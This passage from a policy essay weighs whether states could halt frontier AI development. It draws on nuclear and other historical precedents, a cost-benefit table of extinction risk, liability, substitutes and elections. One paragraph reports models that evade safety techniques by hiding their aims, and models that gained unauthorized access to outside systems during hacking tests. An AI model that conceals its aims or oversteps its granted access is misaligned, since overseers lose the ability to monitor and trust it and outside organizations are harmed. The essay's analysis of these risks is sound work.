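AI Impacts also expects developers to capture more of the value of AI than power companies could capture from cleaner air. At the time, it could point to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and total AI funding of around $100 billion a year. The five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count are now investing about eight times that total, which makes AI Impacts' own cases a weaker guide to AI.

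It also raises a doubt about AI that developers use only internally. When countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper, so limits on use also slowed the technology's development. An AI developer, however, might improve a dangerous system by testing it internally and using it for its own research. Limits on selling AI would then slow its development less than limits on building reactors slowed nuclear power.

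Most of these differences suggest that AI will be harder to stop than the older technologies were. The main exception is the size of the possible harm.

### A danger that developers themselves describe

Nixon's germ weapons could have caused epidemics and a reactor accident could contaminate a region, but few sponsors of such programs have believed that their own technology might kill everyone.

Some leading AI developers say that their technology could be extremely dangerous. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

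Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. According to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also acknowledged that its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop safety measures.

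Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over any they omit. But warning of human extinction goes far beyond normal practice, and it fits what Amodei and others at the company have long said in public.

If officials came to share this belief, the old cases might be a poor guide. Governments tolerated many past dangers because the harm fell on other people, such as the welfare recipients wrongly charged under Robodebt. A danger to all of humanity would also threaten officials and their families, and they could not wait for a disaster before responding, as Germany did after Fukushima. AI Impacts also notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing most plants removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger the world, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

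Nuclear weapons are the best historical evidence against this objection. Leaders on both sides of the Cold War believed that nuclear war could destroy their countries. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The United States and the Soviet Union still kept their arsenals afterward. They set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made keeping the weapons somewhat safer.

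AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that favor stopping it. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons would still have faced the other side's, and each government believed that its own weapons made an attack less likely. Nuclear weapons also do nothing unless someone fires them or there is an accident, whereas part of Anthropic's fear is that an AI system might act against the wishes of everyone involved, including the country that built it.

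A closer precedent for frontier AI dates from 1942, when physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By one later account, the project leader Arthur Compton would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicists' calculations indicated that ignition could not happen, and they went ahead. AI developers have no such calculation, and some continue while estimating a risk tens of thousands of times higher than Compton's limit.

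Belief in the danger has therefore not been enough to stop the firms. Anthropic has long argued that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. A government could reason the same way about foreign rivals.

### What a state would have to believe

The rule B − C − wH < 0 can show which beliefs would lead a state to stop. H should be the expected harm that stopping would prevent, because stopping removes only part of the danger if other countries continue.

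Suppose the US government expects further frontier development to bring the country a net gain of $10 trillion over ten years, so that B − C = 10. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion. The government counts this harm in full, so w = 1.

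| What the government believes | B − C | Harm prevented | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will certainly cause $1 trillion in damage from cyberattacks, and stopping would prevent it | 10 | 1 | 9 | Continue |
| AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and stopping would remove the risk | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Continue |
| The chance is 10%, and stopping would remove it | 10 | 440 | −430 | Stop |
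| The chance is 10%, but rivals will continue, so stopping only lowers it to 9.9% | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Continue |
| The chance is 10%, and a joint halt would lower it to 1% | 10 | 396 | −386 | Stop |
| The chance is 0.1%, stopping would remove it, and safer systems can supply 95% of the gain | 0.5 | 4.4 | −3.9 | Stop |

Ordinary harm is unlikely to be enough to make this government stop. Even a trillion-dollar loss that was sure to happen would not outweigh the expected gain, and governments would have cheaper ways to reduce the loss, such as better computer security. To stop, this government would have to believe that stopping reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.23 percentage points. Amodei's estimate of the total risk is far higher, so a government that believed him and could remove most of the danger by stopping would do so, even if it expected a gain many times larger.

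Governments might fail to stop frontier AI development for two reasons. Officials may think the risk is tiny, which could be a reasonable view when nobody can measure it. Or they may accept that the risk is large but think their own decision will hardly change it. Better evidence of danger would persuade officials who doubt the risk, but not those who expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Those officials would need an agreement they could verify, or enough control over chips to slow everyone down.

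Fear of falling behind a rival would raise the threshold. If the government values staying ahead at another $40 trillion, B − C rises to $50 trillion, and stopping would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.1 percentage points.

### Whether liability and regulation could make AI too expensive

Safety rules helped make American reactors too expensive for many utilities, although no president or Congress ever decided to abandon nuclear power. AI could also become too expensive for many developers if courts and regulators made them pay for the risks it creates.

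Safety rules could make a frontier AI developer unprofitable. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.6 billion on adjusted costs of about $14.5 billion, so rules that raised those costs by 18% would have eliminated it. Reactor costs rose by far more than that. But the comparison with reactors exaggerates the threat, because if every developer had to follow the same rules, they could all raise their prices. Investors will also fund large losses when they expect large profits later, as OpenAI has shown.

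Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A disaster that did $1 trillion of damage would probably bankrupt it, and so would one that did $100 trillion, so its owners have little extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

A government could require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance. But Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A law requiring full coverage could amount to a ban, without any official having to say that AI is too dangerous.

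Governments can also remove such costs. Congress wanted utilities to build nuclear reactors, but private insurers would not fully cover the early plants, so in 1957 it limited the total liability for an accident to $560 million and agreed to provide $500 million of that. The safety rules that later made reactors expensive came mostly after the government and the public had become more worried about accidents. The dangers of AI are thus more likely to make it ruinously expensive if governments already want it less.

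### Whether safer systems could replace it

Incandescent bulbs were easy to ban because better ones were already on sale. If safer AI could do most of the same work, a state would lose little by giving up the dangerous kind. In the example above, even a 0.1% risk justified stopping when a substitute could provide 95% of the gain.

Existing models may be the most realistic substitute for more capable ones. A government could forbid more capable models and let people keep those they already use. Many countries did something similar after Chernobyl, when they gave up plans for new reactors and kept their old ones running. This option weakens the premise that frontier AI is too useful to stop, because most of the evidence of its usefulness comes from models that a halt would not take away.

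But investors have paid for future models as well as present ones. Anthropic's valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 20 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing fast. Governments also hope later models will help in medicine, science and war. A system good enough for an office may not be good enough for an army whose opponent has a better one, so substitutes would probably work least well in military uses, where governments want AI most.

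Safer designs could also give states a reason to continue developing frontier AI. If researchers found a reliable way to control very capable systems, the danger would fall and states would have less reason to stop.

### Whether voters could force a halt

In Italy and Germany, voters pushed their governments to abandon nuclear power, although many officials and companies wanted to keep it. Something similar could happen with AI, since the public is more worried about it than the current American administration is. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) mentions a poll in which 68% of respondents supported a bill to slow AI down. One poll about a general idea is weak evidence, and people who want slower progress may not want to abandon the technology.

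The American elections of November 2026 were a better test. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups favoring AI safety did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and strong legislation became much more likely.

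Most of these complaints concern ordinary harms rather than extinction, but the motive might not matter. A voter who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill helps to slow frontier AI as much as one who fears for humanity. Public anger about jobs and bills, combined with officials' fear of disaster, might restrain frontier AI even if neither could alone. Danger would then be one of several deciding reasons, as it may have been for some American reactors.

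Voters can also change their minds. New Orleans relaxed its ban on facial recognition after 19 months, and several countries turned back toward nuclear power when energy became scarce. A halt to AI could lose support if AI raised incomes or a rival pulled ahead. A serious accident could increase support for a halt, especially if it killed people whom voters could identify.

In the near term, any federal law restricting frontier AI would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
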